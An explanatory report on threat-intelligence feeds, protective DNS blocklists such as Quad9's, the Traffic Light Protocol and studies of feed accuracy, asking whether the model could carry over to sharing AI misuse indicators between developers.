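# Threat-intelligence feeds as a model for sharing AI misuse indicators between developers

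## What indicators, feeds and blocklists are

A threat-intelligence feed is a regularly updated, machine-readable stream of data about malicious activity on the internet. Security companies, non-profits, government agencies and volunteer researchers produce feeds, and other organisations load them into firewalls, mail filters and name servers. Each item in a feed is an indicator, a piece of observable data that points to malicious activity, such as a domain name, an IP address or an email address. A blocklist is the set of entries that a particular system blocks. The system's operator usually compiles it from one or more feeds and need not include everything in them.

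### One lookup, and where a filter steps in

Computers find each other by numerical IP addresses, such as 192.0.2.1, while people use names. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names into addresses. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the steps.

Suppose someone types www.example.com into a browser. The browser passes the name to a stub resolver, a small program on the device, which sends a query to a recursive resolver. An employer, an internet provider or a public service such as Google's runs the recursive resolver, which is usually what "resolver" means on its own. It first checks its cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache holds nothing useful, the resolver queries a root server, at the top of the naming hierarchy. The root server replies with the addresses of the servers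 for .com, and a .com server replies with the addresses of the servers for example.com, which hold the actual record. The resolver gets the IP address from them and returns it to the device. The browser needs this address to connect to the website.

Nearly every connection begins this way, so a resolver can prevent a connection by withholding the answer. Protective DNS is a resolver service that does this for domains on a blocklist. According to *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, such a resolver usually checks both the name in the query and the IP address that comes back, so it can catch a new name that leads to a known bad server. If either matches, the resolver may return the code NXDOMAIN, which means that the domain does not exist. It may instead send the browser to a page that explains the block, or to a "sinkhole", a harmless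 server that the defender controls and can use to see which devices tried to connect.

This is easy to set up, because an organisation only has to change which resolver its network uses. Public services such as the non-profit Quad9 offer it to anyone. Filtering also adds little delay. *Considerations for Protective DNS Server Operators* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the internet's main standards body, reports that response times for filtered and unfiltered answers from the same provider differed by 2 milliseconds or less in most cases. It also reports that the British government's service handled 810 billion queries in 2022 and blocked 11 billion of them, about 1.4%, for 420,000 different domains.

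The number of blocked queries is a poor measure of attacks, though, since one infected machine can repeat the same lookup thousands of times. A filter at the resolver also misses malware that connects straight to an IP address without a lookup, so NSA and CISA advise customers not to rely on protective DNS alone.

### How an indicator reaches a blocklist

In security, the full name for an indicator is "indicator of compromise". The standard account is *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9424. It follows an indicator from discovery to retirement, and an invented case makes the stages easier to see.

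An analyst who takes apart a malicious email attachment finds two indicators. One is the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, so that identical files always have the same hash. The other is the address of the command-and-control server, the machine from which the malware takes its instructions. Before sharing them, she adds context: which group probably sent the file, what the server does in the attack, when she last saw it active and how long it is likely to stay in use. Paine and colleagues consider an indicator without context to be of little use for defence, because the recipient needs it to decide whether to log, watch or block a match. The context also includes provenance, the record of who listed the indicator, when and on what evidence.

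She then packages the indicators in a standard format, often STIX, and sends them out through a feed. Some feeds are free, some cost money, and some are shared only among members of a group. Recipients load the entries into their own systems and choose what happens when one matches. At some point the attacker abandons the server, and an innocent customer may rent the same address. The entry then does harm, so recipients should remove it. Some systems phase indicators out gradually by lowering their confidence scores as they age.

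DNS resolvers usually apply blocklists through a response policy zone, a file that pairs domain names with the answers to give in place of the real ones. Rose and colleagues describe how an operator can set up its server to copy the feed producer's zone automatically, so that a new entry takes effect across a whole network within minutes. A mistaken entry takes effect just as quickly, which is why Magnusson (2024), in *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components*, warns that feeds need careful tuning and monitoring.

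### False positives, precision, base rate and coverage

A false positive is a harmless domain, file or user marked as malicious. Some come from bad evidence and others from entries that are too broad. If a cloud company gives each customer a subdomain, blocking the company's main domain because of one offender cuts off every customer. Keywords are worse, because a rule against every domain containing the word "phishing" would also block sites that teach people to avoid phishing. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend that operators list complete domain names, not keywords or wildcards.

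Four counts are enough to describe how well a feed performs. True positives (TP) are malicious items on the feed, and false positives (FP) are harmless items on it. False negatives (FN) are malicious items missing from the feed, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items not on it. The last column below applies the formulas to a hypothetical internet of one million domains, 10,000 of them malicious, and a feed that lists 1,000 domains, 950 of them malicious.

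| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are truly malicious | TP / (TP + FP) | 95% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that the feed flags | FP / (FP + TN) | about 0.005% |
| Base rate | share of all items that are truly malicious | (TP + FN) / all items | 1% |
| Coverage | share of all malicious items that the feed contains | TP / (TP + FN) | 9.5% |

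In the example, 95% of the domains on the feed are malicious, but the feed misses nine out of ten malicious domains. A producer could truthfully give its "error rate" as either the share of listed domains that are harmless (one in twenty) or the share of harmless domains that are listed (about one in 20,000), and the two are easy to confuse.

The four measures are connected. With coverage *c*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

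precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, harmless items outnumber malicious ones by so much that even a low *f* can fill the list with mistakes. This matters a great deal for AI companies because they look for a few dangerous users among millions of ordinary ones.

Coverage is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody has a complete list of malicious domains to divide by, so researchers substitute a total they can count. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024) pooled indicators from 16 providers and used everything that eventually appeared as the total. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first indicators appeared 30 days after the flaw became public and made up 44% of an eventual 149 IP addresses. Five days later, coverage had reached 98%. These percentages are upper limits,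 because the total leaves out any address that all 16 providers missed. The study covers only six vulnerabilities, and four of its five authors work for a security vendor, but it shows how much a coverage figure depends on the day it is measured.

### Why the most precise indicators are the easiest to change

Attackers read the same feeds as defenders and react to them. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked types of indicator by how hard they are for attackers to change, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. Paine and colleagues base their account of durability on it.

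File hashes are at the bottom. A file that matches a good cryptographic hash is practically certain to be the listed file, but an attacker can change the hash by recompiling the program or altering it trivially. IP addresses and domain names come next. Changing them means finding a new host or registering a new name, which usually takes a little more effort. The Android malware Flubot, however, generated 25,000 candidate domains a month for its command-and-control servers, and its operators needed only some of them to work.

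Higher up are the traces that an attack leaves on a network or device, such as the intervals at which malware contacts its server. Above those are the attacker's tools, and at the top are tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the ways a group works. A group that always breaks in by the same route, then searches the network and then installs ransomware would have to plan a new kind of attack to change that habit. But defenders cannot detect a habit by matching an exact string, and administrators also search networks. Legitimate programs may also send websites the same identifying text as a criminal's tool, sometimes because both use the same software library.

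IP addresses are harder to place in the scheme than hashes. An address is a precise indicator if only the attacker uses it. It is less precise if a cloud provider regularly reassigns it, and less precise still if it belongs to a legitimate web server that the attacker has broken into and that still serves its ordinary visitors. Mobile networks and virtual private networks put many people behind one address at once. Paine and colleagues note that this both weakens the indicator and spares the attacker the trouble of changing addresses.

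Short-lived indicators are still useful. Attackers are often too lazy to change a known hash, so a defender who ignores it because it might change misses an easy chance to stop the attack. Defenders can also combine weak indicators, since two ambiguous signs may be convincing together. It is unclear how steep the trade-off is. The pyramid is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and Paine and colleagues call for research into how pain, fragility and precision relate.

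### The Traffic Light Protocol

An indicator can give away more than its sender wants. It may reveal that a company has suffered a breach, or warn an attacker that someone has noticed him. Senders therefore mark how far a recipient may pass the information on, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). A British government body devised it in 1999, and FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, took charge of standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current text, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels:

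- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, where they need to know. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Specialists also confuse the two amber labels. RFC 9424, by Paine and colleagues, originally reversed their meanings and now carries a correction.

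A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get the source's explicit permission. The protocol has no penalties of its own, and FIRST states that it is not a formal classification scheme. It was designed mainly for communication between people, and FIRST leaves the details of automated exchanges to whoever designs the system. Those details matter for a public resolver, for example, because anyone can send it a lookup and infer from the answer that a domain is on its blocklist. Its operator can therefore hardly act on a TLP:RED domain without disclosing it.

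How well labels work depends on how much members trust each other. In the experience of Paine and colleagues, people share less when a group is large, when its members vary widely in expertise and when they do not know each other well. They share more freely where members meet regularly, follow the handling rules and contribute as well as receive. Some senders protect privacy by removing context, which makes an indicator safer to send but harder to use.

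### From domains to users of AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see much of how people misuse it. It has the email address or phone number behind each account, the payment method and the network addresses from which the user connects. Depending on its privacy terms, it can also examine prompts and the model's answers. It also runs classifiers, automated systems that flag conversations likely to break its rules. Any of these may yield a misuse indicator, meaning data suggesting that someone is using a model for a prohibited and harmful purpose. Indicators tied to a particular account are called account-level signals. When another business builds a product on the model, the company may see only that business's account, and it sees none of this data when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. In response to misuse, the model can refuse a request,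 and the company can restrict an account, ban it or report its owner to the authorities.

It could also warn other developers, and a channel already exists for part of this material. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) invites companies to voluntarily report attacks on AI systems. Its checklist includes familiar indicators, such as IP addresses, domains and hashes, as well as the adversarial prompt, the model's response and the sender's level of confidence. The playbook applies TLP labels to these reports. However, it deals with cybersecurity and expressly excludes AI safety topics such as risks to human life, so a report about a user seeking help with a biological weapon would seem to fall outside it.

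It is unclear whether the arrangement that protects people from malicious domains can also help frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, warn each other of misuse. One obstacle is that misuse indicators are noisy. A hash identifies one file, but a poisoner, a nurse and a novelist may all ask about a toxin in the same words. Misuse indicators also concern users rather than infrastructure, so mistakes can do more harm. The owner of a wrongly blocked domain can often get the error corrected, but a wrongly flagged person could lose access to several companies' models at once and never learn why. Developers also compete for the same customers. A warning may expose a weakness in the sender's product, and rivals could use a shared list of people to turn away to coordinate whom they serve.

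## How Quad9 turns many feeds into one blocklist

Quad9 is a free public resolver that blocks malicious domains and is run by a Swiss non-profit foundation. It opened to the public in 2017, after the Global Cyber Alliance, a security non-profit, asked the infrastructure organisation Packet Clearing House to build it. IBM contributed the address 9.9.9.9. In ADAMnetworks' podcast interview *Defending the DNS* (2025), Quad9's chief technology officer, John Todd, said it had more than 100 million users. Users don't have to register. Once they enter 9.9.9.9 in their network settings, Quad9 checks their lookups against a list it compiles from dozens of outside feeds.

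### From first sighting to refused lookup

In the second half of 2025, Quad9 blocked 224 million lookups of a domain that posed as a support channel for Meta Verified, the paid badge scheme on Facebook and Instagram. Criminals used the domain mainly to forward email in phishing and spam campaigns, according to Quad9's *Trends H2 2025*. The report does not name the supplier that found the domain, but domains from all suppliers reach the blocklist in much the same way.

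Suppliers notice new domains in several ways. Quad9's *About* page mentions malware scans, past behaviour on networks, links to other sites, individual reports, and software that recognises images and text. Image recognition could, for instance, catch Meta's logo on a domain that Meta does not own. The supplier adds the domain to its feed, and Quad9 collects updates several times a day or almost at once, depending on how the supplier publishes.

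Quad9 blocks only some of what it receives. Woodcock (2018), of Packet Clearing House, explained on a mailing list for network operators that Quad9 first scores the data to separate likely threats from likely false positives. It also counts how often lookups match each supplier's entries and uses the count to refine that supplier's reputation score.

Quad9 then applies an allowlist to avoid blocking harmless domains. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this step only as algorithms that examine a domain's attributes, and an older version of the page used the term "whitelisting algorithms". Neither version gives a threshold for blocking. A listing from one trusted supplier is probably enough, because Quad9 presents the variety of its suppliers as a way for one to catch what another misses. That would work badly if several had to agree.

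Each Quad9 server holds its own copy of the finished list, so it can check a lookup without contacting a supplier. When someone clicks a link to the fake support site, the server replies NXDOMAIN, as if the domain did not exist. According to Quad9's *FAQs*, the reply's header shows 0 authority records for a blocked domain and 1 for a domain that does not exist. Browsers do not display this count, but a technician can use it to tell the two cases apart.

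### Response policy zones

*DNS Response Policy Zones (RPZ)* (Vixie and Schryver, 2017) describes the format in which resolvers usually load a blocklist. The draft expired that year, but widely used resolver programs such as BIND and Unbound support the format.

A zone is ordinarily a set of DNS records for part of the naming hierarchy. RPZ uses the same layout for rules: the left side of a record gives the trigger and the right side the action. Red Hat's *Configuring response policy zones in BIND to override DNS records* includes this pair:

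```
example.org      IN CNAME .
*.example.org    IN CNAME .
```

In an ordinary zone, a CNAME record makes one name an alias for another. Here the alias points to a bare dot, the root of the hierarchy, which the resolver treats as an instruction to answer NXDOMAIN. The first rule covers example.org itself, and the second covers every name beneath it. Without the second rule, a phishing page at login.example.org would still load.

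NLnet Labs, which develops Unbound, documents triggers for the name in the query, the IP address in the answer, the client's IP address, and the name or address of the domain's name server. One name-server rule can block hundreds of malicious domains, along with any harmless ones that use the same server.

*DNS RPZ* (Vixie and Schryver, 2016) describes NXDOMAIN as the most common action. Other actions return an empty answer, drop the query or substitute a different record, such as the address of a warning page. PASSTHRU exempts a name from a broader rule, so an operator can keep its allowlist in the same format as its blocklist, and can block a whole domain while leaving one harmless host reachable. Quad9's FAQs do not specify which format its servers load.

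### Complaints and removal

A correction usually starts when someone suspects that a seemingly missing website exists. Quad9 has a public form for checking whether it blocks a domain. Quad9 leaves a few suppliers in sensitive industries such as finance off its *Partners* page, but promises there that the form will always identify the source of a block. The user can also repeat the lookup at 9.9.9.10, Quad9's unfiltered service. If the site loads there, the blocklist is the likely cause.

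Quad9 then investigates with the user and the supplier, and reclassifies the domain if the listing was wrong. The supplier's involvement matters because a correction at Quad9 alone would leave the mistake in every other system that loads the same feed. Quad9's *Help My New COVID-19 Site Is Getting Blocked* advised owners of new sites to reduce the risk of being wrongly blocked by using the same name servers for a new subdomain as for the main domain, and by answering mail to the site's registered contact address, since a supplier might be trying to ask about the site.

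It is less clear what happens to an entry if nobody complains, because Quad9's *Frequently Asked Questions* give no expiry date. Some entries stay useful for years. According to Quad9's *Trends H1 2026*, the resolver still blocks the domain at the centre of a June 2024 attack on polyfill, a code library that more than 100,000 websites had embedded. Lookups of that domain reached 91 million in the first half of 2026. Lookups of the fake Meta domain fell by about a third, to 146 million. Botnets, networks of infected devices, can discard domains much faster. One machine-generated domain drew almost all its traffic in January 2026 and then became inactive.

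### How many suppliers, and how many blocks

Woodcock counted 19 suppliers in 2018, and Quad9's later figures differ. Quad9's *Threat Blocking* gives "around twenty", its homepage gives more than 25, and Todd spoke of about 35 in 2025. In November 2026 the Partners page listed 36, including IBM's X-Force, the security company Proofpoint, Poland's national incident-response team and Swiss Post. This is probably the best figure because the suppliers are named, but it is a minimum because some suppliers are not listed.

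Quad9 does not mention HaGeZi, a blocklist that volunteers maintain, on its Partners page. It says there that it may also use vetted open-source data, which would cover such a list. In September 2025, members of a British computer hardware forum welcomed the news in a thread titled *Quad9 will integrate the HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feeds (TIF) lists*. The list then had 691,626 entries. The thread is weak evidence that Quad9 went on to add it.

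The number of blocks is more doubtful. In September 2026, Quad9's homepage still gave an average of more than 670 million a day. But in *Trends H1 2026*, Quad9 counted 33.9 billion blocked lookups for .com domains over six months, and 6.2 billion for .ru, .biz, .org and .net together. That is about 40 billion, or 220 million a day. To reach an average of 670 million, the remaining top-level domains would have needed another 81 billion blocks, and each had fewer than .net's 1.3 billion. More than sixty of them would have needed nearly as many blocks as .net, which seems unlikely.

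The homepage figure may date from a busier period. In late 2025, a single Mirai botnet domain received 1.8 billion lookups in a month, about 60 million a day. For 2026, "hundreds of millions a day" is a safer estimate.

### What suppliers get in return

Many of the suppliers sell threat data for a living, so Quad9 offers them feedback as a reason to donate it. Whenever Quad9 blocks a lookup, it sends the supplier that listed the domain a record with the exact name, the type of DNS record, the time and a rough location. According to the service's documentation, *threat-intel-api*, Quad9 shifts each location to the nearest city above a minimum population to protect users in small places. It leaves out the user's IP address.

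A supplier can learn from these records whether a campaign is growing and which regions it targets. Todd told ADAMnetworks that suppliers also use the records to improve the data they send to paying customers.

Many of these companies compete, but the terms limit what they reveal to each other. Under the conditions in Quad9's *Threat Intelligence Provider*, each supplier receives records only for the domains it submitted. A company that contributes nothing receives no records, which discourages free-riding. Quad9 also doesn't compete with its suppliers, because it produces no indicators of its own. AI developers could use a neutral intermediary for the same reasons.

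AI developers would find it harder to copy the feedback Quad9 gives its suppliers. Quad9 can leave out personal data because the indicator is a domain, and a supplier mainly needs to know how often people look it up and roughly where. A developer that reported a suspicious account would want to know what another company had found out about the same person.

Quad9's feedback to suppliers has also become more detailed. Woodcock wrote in April 2018 that suppliers received a count of matches, and that Quad9 was not using a clause in its privacy policy that allowed per-country statistics. A sample record dated December 2018 in the documentation includes a city.

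Quad9's agreements with suppliers allow blocking only for security reasons, and the foundation does not block advertisements, web trackers or content. Some of its blocks are less clearly about security, though. Several feeds classify a popular child-tracking app as stalkerware, software for secretly following someone, and Quad9 blocked 251 million lookups of the app's servers in the first half of 2026. It also blocks public pools for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, which are legitimate services, but Quad9 attributes most of the traffic to malware that mines on other people's computers. Most of its blocks under .ax, the Åland Islands' internet domain, were of a handful of torrent trackers, servers that connect people who share files. Quad9 does not explain in *Trends H1 2026* why these were a security risk.

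### Why Quad9 lets some threats through

People can leave Quad9 as easily as they join, and Todd said that it loses users as soon as it blocks a legitimate site. They typically switch to another free resolver, very often one with no filtering, so a false positive can leave a user unprotected against every other domain on the list. Quad9 therefore asks suppliers for entries in which they have very high confidence, and Todd accepts that it misses some threats as a result. He has considered a second service at another address with a broader, less reliable list, but a free service has no per-user income to pay for it.

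Caution also made Quad9 slow to block by IP address, because thousands of sites can share one address at a large hosting company. In mid-2025 Todd still hoped to have a trial version by the end of the year, perhaps starting with addresses that had only ever served threats.

An Australian cryptography site once tested ten filtering resolvers against a public list and found that Quad9 blocked nothing, because the test script did not recognise NXDOMAIN as a block. After Quad9 corrected the script, its resolver blocked 210 of 500 malware entries, 310 of 500 entries for exploits (code that attacks software flaws) and only 44 of 500 phishing entries. Its overall rate of 38% put it fourth, close behind the leader. Quad9 objected that the list probably contained harmless sites, so an unblocked entry was not always a miss. The objection is fair, but nobody had checked how many entries were really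 malicious, so the 38% is hard to interpret as a measure of how much Quad9 misses.

Evidence on false positives is mostly anecdotal. David Redekop, who interviewed Todd for ADAMnetworks and sees about 50 billion lookups a month across his company's network, praised Quad9's low false-positive rate. A member of the hardware forum complained that some more recently added feeds occasionally block genuine sites.

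### Copyright holders and the blocklist

Quad9's resolver can block pirate sites as well as phishing sites, and copyright holders have asked courts to make it do so. Sony Music brought the first major case, which ran in Germany from 2021 to 2023. Quad9 initially tried to block the disputed site only for users whose IP addresses appeared to be German. Sony reached the site from Germany through a virtual private network (VPN), which made the connection appear to come from elsewhere, and the court agreed that Quad9 had not complied.

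The court in Leipzig then held Quad9 liable as a wrongdoer because its resolver played a "central role" in making the copyrighted material available. The higher court in Dresden overturned that ruling. By Quad9's account, the Dresden court gave resolvers the same protection from liability as internet access providers. It also found that Sony had not done enough to pursue the site's hosting company first, and it allowed no further appeal.

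French courts took a different view. In May 2024, the Paris Judicial Court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block pirate sports streams, and Cisco's OpenDNS suspended its service in France that year. In late 2024, the broadcaster Canal+ obtained an order against Quad9. Quad9 complied but planned to appeal, according to Complete Music Update's *Quad9 vows to fight “absurd” web-block injunction in France* (2024).

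TorrentFreak's *DNS Provider Quad9 Sees Piracy Blocking Orders as “Existential Threat”* reports that Quad9 later stayed away from a French court because it could not afford a defence. In March 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the principle of blocking at the resolver in a case involving Google, Cloudflare and Cisco. Advanced Television's *Canal+ welcomes Paris Court anti-piracy DNS ruling* (2026) reports that the court considered such blocking feasible and proportionate.

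In the decisive case, the Qatari broadcaster beIN won an order in May 2026 to block six domains until the tennis season ended on November 14. The French media regulator, Arcom, helped extend the list to 58 domains by September and 118 by late October. Quad9 blocked none of them. beIN asked for a penalty of €580,000 a day, and on October 21 the court set it at €1,000. Earlier that month, the court had refused penalties against Cloudflare and several VPN providers, which had blocked at least some of the domains, and it accepted this as a reasonable effort, as Van der Sar reports in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty* (2026).

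Quad9 announced the next day that it would leave France. *Farewell, France* explains that Quad9 has a single blocklist for all users of its filtered service, so adding the pirate domains would have applied a French ruling to users worldwide. Blocking the domains only in France would have required Quad9 to know which users were there, and it keeps no records of its users. About 20 similar cases were pending, and Quad9 did not expect to survive the combined penalties.

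The argument about location is weaker than it looks. Since November 24, Quad9 has used a database of IP addresses to refuse lookups from France, and it admits that the database will sometimes be wrong. It could have accepted the same kind of errors in blocking the pirate domains. After the Sony case it had reason to fear that a court would punish an imperfect block, but the Paris court had just been more tolerant. The principle seems to have mattered more. In *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs* (2026), Van der Sar asked why Quad9 preferred a withdrawal that affects far more people, and Todd answered that it did not want to help build "the tools of censorship".

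Cloudflare's *Quad9’s withdrawal from France* (2026) presents the case as a warning about mandatory blocking, though Cloudflare has an interest as a defendant in similar cases. French users who never watched a pirated match have lost Quad9's protection against malware. Quad9's agreements with its suppliers prevent the suppliers from widening the list's purpose, but they do not bind courts. A shared list of suspected AI misusers would probably attract similar demands.

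The tennis order also shows that blocks can outlast the order that required them. Nine days after it ended, Google's resolver still blocked 22 of the 118 domains in France, including all six from the original order. TorrentFreak, the news site Van der Sar writes for, had registered one of those six a month earlier and inherited the block. It asked Arcom whether a new owner can get a domain unblocked, but Arcom did not respond.

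### Telling users about a block

People often cannot tell when a domain has been blocked. *SAC127*, published in May 2025 by the Security and Stability Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, warns that users may mistake a block for a technical fault and do something risky in response. For example, they might switch to a resolver without a filter.

The ICANN announcement *SSAC has published SAC127* summarises that report's recommendations. Anyone who blocks domains should understand the technical and policy consequences, have a clear goal and a transparent, reviewed process for choosing what to block, and avoid harming unrelated users. They should also avoid affecting users and networks outside their control, which is close to Quad9's argument against applying a French order worldwide. Resolver operators should tell users about a block through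 Extended DNS Errors, numbered codes that a resolver can attach to its reply. Separate codes cover blocks under the operator's own security policy, blocks that an outside party demands and filtering that the customer requested.

Quad9 now sends users in France such a code, number 18 ("Prohibited"), with a short note about the legal situation. Browsers do not display it, so most people notice only that websites have stopped loading. Quad9 once considered sending people to an information page for its ordinary security blocks, but its current *Frequently Asked Questions* still describe a plain NXDOMAIN response. Even if browsers displayed the codes, a number alone would not tell users who had listed the domain or how to object. Quad9's public form identifies the supplier, but it helps only people who already suspect a block.

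## What studies found about the accuracy and overlap of feeds

Quad9 scores its suppliers, but those scores cover a few dozen feeds from one customer's viewpoint. Since 2019, several research groups have collected and compared feeds themselves. They found that most entries appear on only one feed, and that it is very hard to determine how many entries are correct.

### Six measures of a feed

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) defined six measures for comparing feeds and applied them to 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, collected from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds came from public sources, paid services and ThreatExchange, a closed platform that Facebook ran for companies to share threat data. In the table, A is the feed under study, B is another feed, and n( ) means "the number of indicators in".

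| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | how many indicators A listed during the study | n(A) |
| Differential contribution | share of A's indicators missing from B | n(A but not B) / n(A) |
| Exclusive contribution | share of A's indicators missing from every other feed | n(A and no other feed) / n(A) |
| Latency | delay between an indicator's first appearance on any feed and its appearance on A | time on A − earliest time on any feed |
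| Accuracy | share of A's indicators that belong on A | at most n(A without known errors) / n(A) |
| Coverage | share of the indicators that belong on A that A contains | at most n(A) / n(items known to belong on A) |

Differential contribution depends on which feed a company already has. Suppose feed A has 100 entries, feed B has 1,000, and they share 50. A company that already has B would find half of A's entries new, while a company that already has A would find 95% of B's entries new.

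"Accuracy" here means precision. Anyone with timestamped copies of the feeds can calculate the first four measures. Accuracy and coverage also require knowing which indicators are malicious, so Li and colleagues could calculate only upper limits for them.

### Many feeds, few shared entries

The feeds differed greatly in size. One feed of scanners, which are computers that probe others for weaknesses, listed 361,004 addresses, while another listed 1,572. Large feeds rarely contained most of the addresses on small ones. Of all the addresses on the scanner feeds, 73% were on only one feed. The share was 88% for computers that guess passwords and over 97% for botnets, malware servers, spam and attacks on software flaws. Li and colleagues again found little overlap when they analysed 2016 data from 43 of the same feeds.

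To estimate accuracy, researchers compiled a list of IP addresses that a feed should not contain. These were addresses that were unreachable when the feed added them, the addresses of 12,009 consistently popular domains, and those of five content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from shared machines. Of the 47 feeds they studied, 33 contained at least one unreachable address, and 21 contained addresses of popular domains, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. In one spam feed, 78.7% of the addresses were unreachable, but this was probably deliberate, since some spam lists include every address that a known criminal controls, even those not in use.

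These checks catch only blatant mistakes. A feed could pass all of them and still list thousands of harmless small websites.

The researchers had a better test for scanner feeds because the University of California, San Diego, runs a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them in a few minutes is almost certainly scanning. In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million such computers. The scanner feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, and 85% of these also appeared in the telescope's records. But those matches made up less than 2% of the scanners the telescope recorded. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%.

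Most entries on the scanner feeds were correct, but the feeds missed nearly all scanners. A buyer who checked only whether the listed entries were correct would have concluded that the feeds were good.

### Paid feeds overlap little too

Expensive feeds may be more complete. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined data from two leading vendors in a market where such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences normally keep this data from researchers, but one of the researchers analysed it while interning at a company that subscribed to both vendors. The company allowed publication provided that neither it nor the vendors could be identified.

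Both vendors tracked groups of attackers, often under different names. The researchers used a public table to match the names and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to follow. For these groups, the average overlap between 2013 and 2018 was 2.8% for IP addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file hashes. The highest figure for any one group was 21.0%, for IP addresses. The method favored higher overlap, because it counted an indicator as shared even if the vendors listed it many months apart.

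In a wider comparison for late 2018, which did not depend on group names, about 13% of the first vendor's indicators were also on the second vendor's feed. Only 1.3% of the second's were on the first's, because the second feed had about ten times as many indicators. Less than 1% of either vendor's indicators appeared on any of four large free feeds.

When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this is a rough figure based on only 44 indicators. With a delay that long, an attacker who needs a server for only a week could be done with it before the slower vendor lists it.

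Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations paid for threat intelligence. They worried about false alarms, which take up analysts' time, but few worried about what their feeds missed. A security manager at an internet provider said that one paid source had negative value because of its false alarms. Some interviewees valued a source because it sent little. Quad9 similarly asks its suppliers for only their most certain entries. The interviews suggest that buyers put little pressure on vendors to improve coverage, although 14 people cannot represent the whole market.

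### Three weeks late

A feed entry helps only if it arrives before the attacker stops using the listed address. *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds* (Griffioen, Booij and Doerr, 2020) followed 17 free feeds for 14 months and another 7 for 7 months. It compared their entries with a large network operator's traffic records, which showed when computers had contacted the listed addresses. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. Griffioen's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the study, gives the average delay as 21 days.

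Li and colleagues found much shorter delays for scanners. In all but one of the feeds they measured, the typical entry appeared one to three days after the telescope first recorded the address. The delays probably differ because a scanner contacts thousands of machines and soon reaches a sensor, while a server that controls malware may communicate only with machines it has already infected.

Griffioen and colleagues also measured originality, which is close to Li's exclusive contribution. Buyers want original entries because they don't want to pay twice for the same data. But if nearly every entry on every feed is original, each producer is probably sampling a small part of a very large population, and even all the feeds together will miss most of it.

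Research has also found that blocking listed IP addresses can cut off many harmless services that share them. *Quantifying the impact of blocklisting in the age of address reuse* examines the same problem in 151 public blocklists. Because people share addresses and providers reassign them, an entry that correctly identified an attacker can still block innocent people.

### A week of real lookups

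Comparisons of whole feeds are a poor guide to what a protective DNS service would block in practice, because users never look up most of the listed domains. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) tested three free lists on real users' lookups in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* Plonka works for WiscNet, a Wisconsin education and research network, and Palacio and Perouli are at Marquette University.

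From June 19 to 25, 2025, the researchers captured more than 890 million DNS responses from the resolvers of a network that serves hundreds of research and educational institutions. They anonymised the users' IP addresses and analysed only activity involving domains on the lists. They worked out what each list would have blocked, without actually blocking anything.

One list was a collection of phishing and scam domains from the Open Threat Exchange (OTX), which the security company LevelBlue runs. Another was the threat-intelligence list from HaGeZi, a volunteer project. The last was a malware list from Toulouse Capitole University in France. All three are meant to block only threats, not advertising, gambling or pornography.

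The responses contained 1.79 million different names. Of these, 27 matched the OTX list, 2,907 matched the HaGeZi list and 236 matched the Toulouse list. Three names matched both the OTX and HaGeZi lists, 27 matched both the HaGeZi and Toulouse lists, and none matched both the OTX and Toulouse lists.

The three lists together matched 3,140 different names, about 0.18% of those that users looked up. The matches for each list add up to 27 + 2,907 + 236 = 3,170, but this sum includes 30 names twice because they matched two lists. No name matched all three, because none matched both OTX and Toulouse.

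| List | Matched names | Also on another list | On no other list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTX phishing and scams | 27 | 3 | 24 (89%) |
| HaGeZi threat intelligence | 2,907 | 30 | 2,877 (99%) |
| Toulouse malware | 236 | 27 | 209 (89%) |
| All three combined | 3,140 | 30 | 3,110 (99%) |

HaGeZi's list alone would have caught 93% of what the three lists would have caught together, and the OTX list alone would have caught less than 1%. Plonka and colleagues did not check how many of the matched names were malicious, so a list full of mistakes could also have produced 2,907 matches, and the figures don't show that HaGeZi's list is the best of the three.

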